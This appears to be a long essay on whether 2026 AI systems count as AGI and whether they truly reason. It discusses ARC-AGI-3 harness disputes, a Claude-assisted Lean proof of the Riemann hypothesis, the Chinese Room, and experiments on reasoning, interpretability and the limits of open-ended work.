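Most other models still score near zero on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek's October model, V4.1 Flash, scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that gap may come from the harness, but it is also what one would expect if these models had learned a type of puzzle without learning how to deal with new ones. The answer therefore differs between systems, and the case against calling all of them soft depends on a handful of the most expensive models.

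### The harness dispute

Astra's two scores come from the same model playing the same games, so the difference must come from the software around it. OpenAI had complained about that software in July, when it found that ARC Prize's official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, and had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew past 175,000 characters.

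OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, a method called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize had a good reason to be strict. Before the release, it hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, then tried these harnesses on the rest of the public set. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The improvement came from strategies that people had written into the harness, and it did not carry over to the other game.

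OpenAI's settings contain no strategies for the games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepted general settings that a company offers to all its developers, as long as testers report them. ARC Prize now publishes scores from two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction.

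Memory seems to explain most of the 37-point gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. But the headline overstates the case, because the adapter contributed no knowledge of the games, so the ability to learn them must have come from the model. A person who forgot every thought after each move and had only a notebook would also play badly, but the human testers kept their memories.

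The lower score is still useful because it measures how well a model selects what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Outsiders also cannot read the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so they cannot check what the model retains from one move to the next.

Many news reports, including The Next Web's launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but the two figures come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase in two months.

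### New games or familiar ones?

The hidden games were new to the models, but by summer their format was not. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles with rewards for exploring, planning and recovering from mistakes. Anthropic has not explained how Opus 5 quadrupled the previous record on ARC-AGI-3. But on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Fable 5.

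This single comparison concerns Opus 5 rather than Astra, but it suggests that some of the rise since March came from practice with this kind of game. The result can still be meaningful, since people who have played many video games also learn new ones faster. But ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a player takes during the test. Chollet's own measure also counts a system's prior experience against it, and by that measure Astra would look much less efficient than a person.

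Astra also cost more than the human testers. ARC Prize paid them about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. The run in which Astra scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in that set.

ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, is quoted on OpenAI's launch page calling Astra "a meaningful step change". But ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, and says it had warned from the start that a full score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games cover only a small part of that. Each game has fixed rules and a definite end, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect. Because ARC Prize gave the warning before any model had done well, its caution is not a case of the AI effect. By late November it had not released a successor to the games,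 but it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Mathematical research is a different test of novelty, because no training text contains the answer to an open problem. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, comes close to such a test. Its problems are unpublished, and those in Tier 4, the hardest level, are difficult enough to be short research projects. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. OpenAI reported a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

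Unlike open research problems, FrontierMath problems have known answers that a computer can check. In the same month, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to one of the most famous open problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The problem is to determine whether their solutions always remain smooth in three dimensions or can break down. According to the AGI Society, the proposed proof came from an unreleased model more capable than Astra, and OpenAI then used Astra to translate it into a form that software could check. The proof was still awaiting independent scrutiny on 10 September.

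The strongest case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs and is closely related to the prime numbers. The function equals zero at every negative even integer, and the hypothesis states that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If this is true, the standard estimate of how many primes there are below a number *x* is never wrong by much more than the square root of *x*.

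Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had found a proof with Claude. He published a four-page note and the proof itself, which is more than 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files. He and Claude had worked on it intensively for about six weeks.

Alpöge says he chose the direction of the research and steered it towards a promising approach, while Claude proposed and developed many of the arguments. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives an example from his note. One part of the proof uses a chain of theta lifts, which transfer certain highly symmetrical functions from one mathematical setting to another, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he had not mastered some of the mathematics involved. He works for the company that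 sells Claude, and the announcement came in the week of its stock market debut, so his division of the credit deserves some caution, although the correctness of the proof does not depend on it.

### What Lean can establish

Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel rejects any step that does not follow logically from what came before. Claude can make mistakes, but because of this check, nobody has to trust its judgement.

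A Lean file can still pass this check without proving what its author claims. The author may have misstated the theorem slightly, or the proof may rely on an extra assumption, which in the worst case could be the theorem itself. The kernel accepts whatever statement and assumptions it receives, so people have to examine both. The kernel might also contain an error.

HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes how one checker, Sutherland, dealt with each of these risks. He confirmed that the theorem in the files matches the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. He found that the proof uses only the three basic assumptions Lean users normally accept. He also ran the proof through separately written checking programs, one of which took three and a quarter minutes.

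Reports from 20 November describe the proof as unverified, but on 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, which promotes the Lean language, and the Mathlib Initiative issued a joint statement certifying "that both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two of the checkers behind this statement have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The certificate covers the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved the generalised version, which extends it to a wider family of functions, and Sutherland's checks included statements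 related to that version.

In December the proof was formally verified, but hardly anyone could explain it. Lean can establish that a theorem is true without showing people why. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, and its president, Martin Bridson, says they date from "a pre-AI era". The Oxford mathematician James Maynard welcomed the solution but called its AI origin "slightly unsatisfying", and pointed out that nobody fully understands the argument yet.

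A specialist chose the approach, so none of this shows that Claude would have found the proof by itself. Much of the work combined existing techniques, as most mathematics does. But generations of mathematicians had those techniques and failed to find a proof, so there was none for Claude to copy.

### Has AGI arrived?

When OpenAI released Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, called it the beginning of "the AGI era" and said that, for him personally, "I do think we're there". Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted in its 10 September comparison that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Both also have a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia sells the chips such models run on.

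The AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed and found many gaps. For Turing's imitation game, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, which a language model can't attempt without a robot body. Astra's results on practical computer work were much less impressive than its results in mathematics. OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a desktop computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores are hard to interpret without human scores for comparison, but both are well below the maximum.

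The AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Astra did not produce the Navier–Stokes proof, so the proof cannot show that Astra is AGI. The same caution applies to the ten tasks that Marcus cited in reply to Huang. One task is to make a Nobel-calibre discovery, and Claude's Riemann proof is a plausible candidate. Another is to convert proofs into checkable form, which resembles Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof. These achievements cannot be counted together because the rules exclude a collection of separate systems.

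In February, before any of these results, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks made the strongest academic argument that AGI already exists. By the three tiers of evidence they set out in Nature, the leading models lacked only revolutionary scientific discoveries. The Riemann proof comes close to filling that gap, though a sceptic could say that the discovery belongs to Alpöge and Claude together. Their case is now stronger, but it still depends on their view that general intelligence means competence across many domains, whereas ARC Prize asks whether a system can learn *any* human skill as efficiently as a person. The best models of late 2026 have a good claim to be AGI by the first definition, but their success at learning puzzle games is too small a sample to decide whether they meet the second.

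### What "narrow" can still mean

Deep Blue was narrow because it could only play chess. A model that can write software, do research mathematics, and learn games it has never seen in fewer moves than most people is not narrow in that sense. People who still call such systems narrow need a different definition of the word.

*ARC-AGI-3* argued in the spring that reasoning models can automate a domain if they learned enough about it in training and can use an exact check to find out whether an answer is right. It claimed that human reasoning does not depend on domain knowledge in this way. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well, since the literature is vast and Lean can check every step of a proof. The Riemann proof therefore fits the theory.

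Astra's success at the games is harder to reconcile with the first condition. The designers had removed almost everything a model could know in advance, and six months later a model was learning the games faster than people. Training on similar games may explain part of that, but the claim that these models can reason only about subjects they already know is much weaker than it was in March.

The second condition has held up better. A game shows the player when a level is complete, and Lean accepts or rejects a proof. Many of the unfamiliar situations people face have no such signal. Someone who takes over a failing school, or has to decide whether a friend wants advice or just company, may never find out whether they chose well. If the best systems are still narrow, it is probably because they can handle many kinds of new problems only when there is a built-in way to check for success. The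 games and proofs cannot settle whether this is true, because all of them came with such a check.

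## Do today's systems reason, or do they reproduce patterns from their training?

A proof that passes Lean's checks is correct no matter how the machine that helped write it works. Success in mathematics and puzzle games is therefore good evidence of which problems a system can solve but weak evidence of how it solves them. A model might work through a problem, as the steps it writes out suggest, or it might adapt similar material from its training. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) suggests that language models only track which word forms tend to follow which, and that testers read reasoning into the output.

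The two descriptions overlap. Long division is a pattern that children learn from examples, and a child who applies it to new numbers is reasoning by most people's standards. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) defines logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, which leaves room for steps learned from someone else. Experiments can measure how far a learned pattern generalizes to new cases. But Searle's best-known argument is that even perfect performance would not show that a machine understands anything.

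### The Chinese Room

In his 1980 paper, Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which symbols to pass back. He doesn't know that they call the first batch a script (background facts about restaurants, for example), the second a story and the third questions. They also call the symbols he returns answers, and the rules a program, which he doesn't know either. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so quickly, that his answers match a native speaker's. He also receives stories and questions in English, and answers those just as well.

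Searle's English and Chinese answers look equally good to an outsider. But he understands the English questions, while he answers the Chinese ones by manipulating symbols that mean nothing to him. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program and still understands no Chinese, so he concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

The objection Searle called the systems reply is that the man is only one component. Nobody expects a computer's processor to understand Chinese by itself, and the whole system of man, rulebook and paper may understand it even if the man doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that his head now holds two systems, one that understands English and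 one that understands Chinese, and that the first has no access to the second. Searle thinks this begs the question, because the only reason to credit the Chinese system with understanding is that it gives the right answers. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the man's own report is enough to establish what the system understands.

Language models don't follow a rulebook that someone wrote, but Searle meant his argument to cover simulated brains too. In another version, the man opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes that copies the firing of a Chinese speaker's neurons, and Searle argued that the man still doesn't understand Chinese.

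Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument predicts no failures, and no test score could count for or against it. It also leaves open whether the program uses a general method or an enormous list of stored replies. Researchers try to answer that question in the experiments below.

### Changing the names and numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the test, then ran 25 language models on them. A model that had worked out how to solve a question should do equally well on every version.

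For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was towards the high end of the scores on versions with new names or numbers, possibly because the original questions had leaked into the training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The gap between a model's scores on the best and worst versions was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, both small models.

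Those gaps are weaker evidence than they look. By chance alone, a model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would typically score about 18 points higher on the best of 50 such tests than on the worst. The fall in the average score is better evidence, but it was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study.

Every model became less accurate as conditions were added to a question, and accuracy fell faster with each extra condition. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that, so an hour costs $31. A harder version cuts the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which lowers the total to $24. The hardest adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which lowers it to $18. Mirzadeh and colleagues read the faster decline as a sign of pattern matching, but each condition also gives a model another chance to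 make an ordinary mistake.

Accuracy fell most when problems included irrelevant information. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such details cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy by over 65%, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also did much worse.

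Some of the models did no better after seeing eight worked solutions to the same question without the irrelevant fact, which should have made the intended method obvious. This makes it harder to excuse their mistakes as a fair guess that the fact mattered, even though word problems rarely include facts that don't. A few models that were weaker on the ordinary questions did improve considerably with the worked solutions.

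### Longer puzzles

The next Apple experiment, reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), made four puzzles longer without changing their rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another using a third. Only one disc may move at a time, and a larger disc may never rest on a smaller one. The method is the same for any number of discs, but a stack of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs take 31 and eight take 255.

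"The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 paper from Apple, tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on puzzles of increasing size, with 25 attempts at each size. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight discs. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write less before answering, although they were well below their output limit. Including the solution method in the prompt made no meaningful difference.

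Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the experiment had measured the wrong thing. The comment credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of its complaints, about the river-crossing puzzle, was plainly correct. In that puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, but the models were still marked as failing when they didn't find one.

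Lawsen's other main complaint was about the length of the answers. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each Hanoi move takes about ten, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 12 discs. The models' accuracy fell to zero well below 12 discs, but Lawsen argued that they were cutting their answers short on purpose. One had written, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the solution for 15 discs, several models almost always got it right. He admits that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model could reproduce it from memory.

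Another possible explanation is that small errors add up. Lawsen mentions this argument only to reject it, on the grounds that it assumes models cannot recognise their own limitations and adapt to them. Still, if a model got each move right 99% of the time and never corrected a mistake, its chance of a perfect solution would fall steeply with the number of discs:

| Discs | Moves needed | Chance of no mistakes |
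|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

The model's grasp of the method is the same in every row, although this looks like a collapse. Trouble carrying out the method, rather than finding it, would also explain why supplying it didn't help the models.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable river-crossing puzzles and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. They showed that the models made their first mistake early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight discs, so most failures were wrong moves rather than shortened answers. A constant chance of error per move doesn't explain all of their results either, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

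Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and gave it the current position of the discs before each request. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies working together did worse, and often moved discs back and forth endlessly. But in solvable river crossings, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take up to 200 moves. It struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where there are few ways to avoid a dead end.

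I find the Hanoi result with short requests the strongest evidence of a real weakness, because length can't explain the failures and the model has much less to remember. But the result comes from one model and ten attempts at each size.

### Do the newest models still fail this way?

None of these experiments used a model from 2026. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a later Hanoi test that stopped at eight discs to avoid the length problem, but it again used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models. The results therefore do not show whether the best current models would miscount the kiwis or lose track of eight discs.

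Indirect evidence suggests that the weakness has shrunk. In 2024, new names and numbers already barely affected GPT-4o. A model that could never carry out more than a hundred dependent steps would have been little use in writing the Riemann proof. But Lean rejects a faulty step, so the author can repair it, whereas the models had no such check in Apple's puzzles. So a model may have become much better at recovering from mistakes without making far fewer of them.

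Shojaee and colleagues did not let the models use tools such as a programming environment, citing the Chinese Room to argue that someone can use a tool well without understanding the problem. That is a reasonable way to test unaided reasoning. But Searle's room never gives a wrong answer, so his conclusion doesn't depend on whether a model fails at eight discs or succeeds at twenty.

### Orbits without gravity

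A model can also give right answers for the wrong reasons, which a test of accuracy may miss. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) looked for this using planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later found the law of gravity, which explained the ellipses and many other things. The researchers tested whether a model that could predict orbits as well as Kepler had also learned Newton's law.

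They trained a small neural network, with the same kind of architecture as a language model, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted the positions in new solar systems almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

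If the network had learned to predict orbits using Newton's law of gravity, it should have needed only a few examples to learn to predict forces. Instead, the forces it predicted were badly wrong. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best matched the network's predictions, and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they ran the same search on a simple comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law every time.

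Researchers found a similar result with the board game Othello. Networks trained on records of games chose legal moves over 99% of the time. When the researchers trained one of them to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but in a way that left the same moves legal. It had learned little about the position beyond what it needed to pick a legal move.

These small networks were trained only on orbits or Othello. Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each one 450 positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them, and asked it to fill in the rest, without saying that the numbers were forces. A physicist who guessed that they were would need to work out only one constant, and the models' training data certainly included Newton's law. Most of their answers were poor. But the test covered only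 five solar systems, and a model may have learned the law and still fail to recognise it in a column of unlabelled numbers.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the original failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn during training that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. It never fully learned this, and without accurate distances it could hardly discover a law that depends on distance.

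Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. The network then learned to fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continue the curve, much as Kepler did. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit the whole curve and learned to represent forces instead. The researchers had not programmed the law of gravity into it, but they knew which restriction would lead it toward Newton's approach.

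The same kind of network can therefore learn either a shortcut or the underlying law. Training rewards accurate predictions, so it does not favor the law when a shortcut predicts just as well.

### How a language model adds

Researchers can sometimes directly observe how a language model reaches an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a simplified stand-in for the model from parts that each respond to a recognisable concept, and traced how those parts influenced one another as it answered a question. They then strengthened or suppressed those concepts in the real model to see whether its answer changed as expected.

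The model added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimated the rough size of the answer, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, in which you add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens. It had presumably learned to add from one kind of example and to explain addition from another. A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence of what happened inside it.

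The part of the model that handled 6 and 9 when it added 36 and 59 was also active in quite different settings, such as working out the year of a journal from its volume number. The model had learned a pattern that works on sums it has never seen, rather than simply memorising that 36 plus 59 is 95.

The researchers also asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before starting the second line, the model activated "rabbit" as a possible ending, and it then wrote a line that led to it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. This was a surprise, because a system trained to predict the next word might be expected to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

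The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations captured only part of the computation. Haiku was also a small model by the standards of the time. The study shows that a language model can plan ahead and combine general rules, but not how often it does either.

### Jagged intelligence

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the mix of striking successes and odd failures is informative. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), she asks how a system that beats people at advanced mathematics can fail at primary-school problems, or answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when someone rewords it. People's abilities tend to go together, so someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add fractions. With AI, success at one task is a much weaker guide to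 success at a similar one. Researchers call this pattern jagged intelligence.

Mitchell thinks standard tests conceal the problem. In 2018, researchers described a neural network that was very good at telling malignant skin lesions from harmless ones, but it relied partly on rulers, which doctors had more often placed beside the malignant lesions in the photographs. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Exams designed for people are a particularly poor guide, because they work only if the candidate hasn't memorised a large part of the internet. She would like AI researchers to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals and have learned to design controls that rule out simpler explanations for a correct answer.

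She also writes that these failures "have not gone away" as the systems have improved, but her main example, the kiwi problem, comes from tests of 2024 models. Her broader point doesn't depend on that example. A machine that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis could still make a mistake that no mathematician would make, and you couldn't tell this from a record of its greatest successes.

### People take shortcuts too

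In 2021 Bender and her co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string together likely sequences of words without understanding them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied the following year, as Bender reports, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". The joke has a serious argument behind it. If failing when a problem's surface details change proves that a machine doesn't reason, then by the same standard most people don't reason either.

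The psychologist Peter Wason devised a famous example in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the task is to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Typically only about one person in ten gets this right, and many choose the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is on the back. But when the same logical problem is about people in a bar, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult, most people see at once that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

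So a system can be sensitive to the surface details of a problem and still be able to reason. People learn methods in familiar settings and don't always recognise when to use them elsewhere, and the same may be true of language models. But most people who get the card problem wrong can follow the explanation and then apply it to new cards, whereas some models in the kiwi experiment repeated the mistake after being given eight worked examples.

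The other argument against the sceptics is that Claude had no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy. The proof combines known techniques, but if that makes Claude's contribution pattern matching, then a good deal of human mathematics is pattern matching too.

### Three questions in one

People who ask whether a machine really reasons may be asking whether its output is new, whether its method generalises, or whether it thinks as people do. These questions can have different answers for the same machine. A pocket calculator, for example, can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, and its method works for any numbers that fit on the display, but that method is nothing like a person's.

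The easiest part of the question to settle is whether the output is new. The best models of 2026 have helped produce results that were not in any model's training data, so they do more than reproduce what they were trained on.

Whether a model's methods generalise depends on the task. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of addition also worked in unfamiliar settings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved river-crossing puzzles with 100 pairs, but the same Gemini model could not reliably apply the Hanoi method to eight discs. The orbit experiments suggest that results vary because a network learns a general law when its data and design favour one, and otherwise may learn a shortcut. Newer models probably have more general methods than these did, but good scores alone can't establish that, so researchers would need to repeat the surface-change tests on them.

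The little direct evidence on whether the models think as people do mostly suggests that they don't. Claude 3.5 Haiku added numbers using a method that nobody teaches, but its explanation gave the usual school method instead. It did plan its rhymes much as a poet might, so the answer may differ between skills even within one model. Although it gets the sum right, its arithmetic is soft AI by the Middlesex lecturer's definition, which requires hard AI to solve problems the way people do.

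## What do today's systems still fail at in open-ended work?

An employer doesn't need to care whether a model adds the way people do, as long as the accounts are right, but keeping accounts involves much more than adding. Unlike a benchmark question, which comes with a defined problem and the relevant facts and has a known answer, a job requires someone to work out what the problem is, collect the facts from colleagues and old files, and decide when the result is good enough.

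Scores on set problems therefore tend to overstate a system's abilities. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out that test designers often calibrate questions to earlier AI systems instead of to people and favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. Hong and colleagues gave leading models some of the work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would judge a person's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%, although Astra had scored 98% on Epoch's hardest mathematics problems. After new versions of both models came out in November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that they and four other models still fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

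### Learning on the job

Language models normally lack continual learning, the ability to keep getting better at a job while doing it, as a new employee usually does over the first few months. They lack it because their developers stop adjusting their weights (the connection strengths in the network) when training ends. Whatever a model picks up during a task stays in its context, the text it can take in at once, and is lost when the session ends unless the harness saves it in notes.

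Developers could keep training a model while it is in use, but training a neural network on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A company would also have to keep retesting a model that changed every day. And since one set of weights serves many customers, something the model learned from one firm's files might appear in its answers to another.

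Notes are a partial substitute. A model can reread its notes on a client before every task, which most people don't do. But notes contain only what the model identified as important and could put into words, and a lot of skill is hard to write down. An experienced editor may know that a paragraph is wrong before she can say why. The gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores showed that this limitation hurts performance even in simple puzzle games.

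GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations that OpenAI introduced in 2025, gave an early sign of the same problem in professional work. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, expert graders rated the best model close to human professionals overall. Models did well when they were given the brief, the data and the required format. They seemed to do worse in occupations where people build connections over time or infer what a client's request leaves unsaid.

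### Learning from few examples

Models also need far more data than people do to learn in the first place. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child has met fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is over 100,000 times as many words.

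The comparison slightly overstates the model's inefficiency, because the model learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages from its text, while the child also learns from seeing, touching and having people respond. A trained model can also often pick up a new task from a few examples in its context. But children learn to talk from far fewer than a trillion words, so people must either start with more useful built-in structure or learn more from each example.

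Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, applied this argument to driving in November 2026, two days after the Riemann proof was announced. Elon Musk had said the proof showed that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that we still don't have level-5 self-driving cars, which could drive anywhere and in any conditions a person could manage (NDTV, 2026). He wrote that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, whereas developers have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

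One person answered that the 17-year-old had 17 years of training. That is a good point, because a learner driver already knows how objects move, what a red light means and that a child may run after a ball. But 17 years is only about 100,000 waking hours. If developers really have billions of hours of data, they have at least 10,000 times as much, and most of it is about driving.

Another reply was that driverless cars already carry paying customers. That is true, and it shows that machines can drive. But these taxis work within chosen service areas, so they don't meet LeCun's level-5 standard, and their success doesn't show that they learned efficiently. A car that drives very well inside one city is a fairly typical soft AI in the range sense.

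The point about robots may be the first to become outdated. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 can control physical robots on tasks it had no explicit training for. Anthropic's video shows the robots solving a puzzle cube, unscrewing a bottle cap and drawing a picture. Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, against 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic ran that test itself, and a simulation leaves out much of what makes a real kitchen difficult. Still, a general model that can operate a robot without special training has some of the transferable knowledge that LeCun credits to children.

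### Small mistakes in long tasks

Open-ended work also tends to be long, so small error rates can ruin it, as in the Tower of Hanoi calculation. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent and fatal unless corrected, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Under the same assumptions, it has about an 80% chance of completing 22 steps and a 50% chance of completing 69. This helps explain why a model's time horizon is much shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%.

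Error correction changes the result dramatically. If the agent catches and repairs a share *c* of its mistakes, its chance of completing *n* steps becomes

$$\bigl(1 - 0.01(1-c)\bigr)^n$$

| Mistakes caught and repaired | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.7% |
| Half | 61% | 8% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 61% |

Catching nine out of ten mistakes is as good as making a tenth as many. People rely on this all the time. An accountant makes many mistakes in a year, but when a total doesn't balance, she goes back to look for them.

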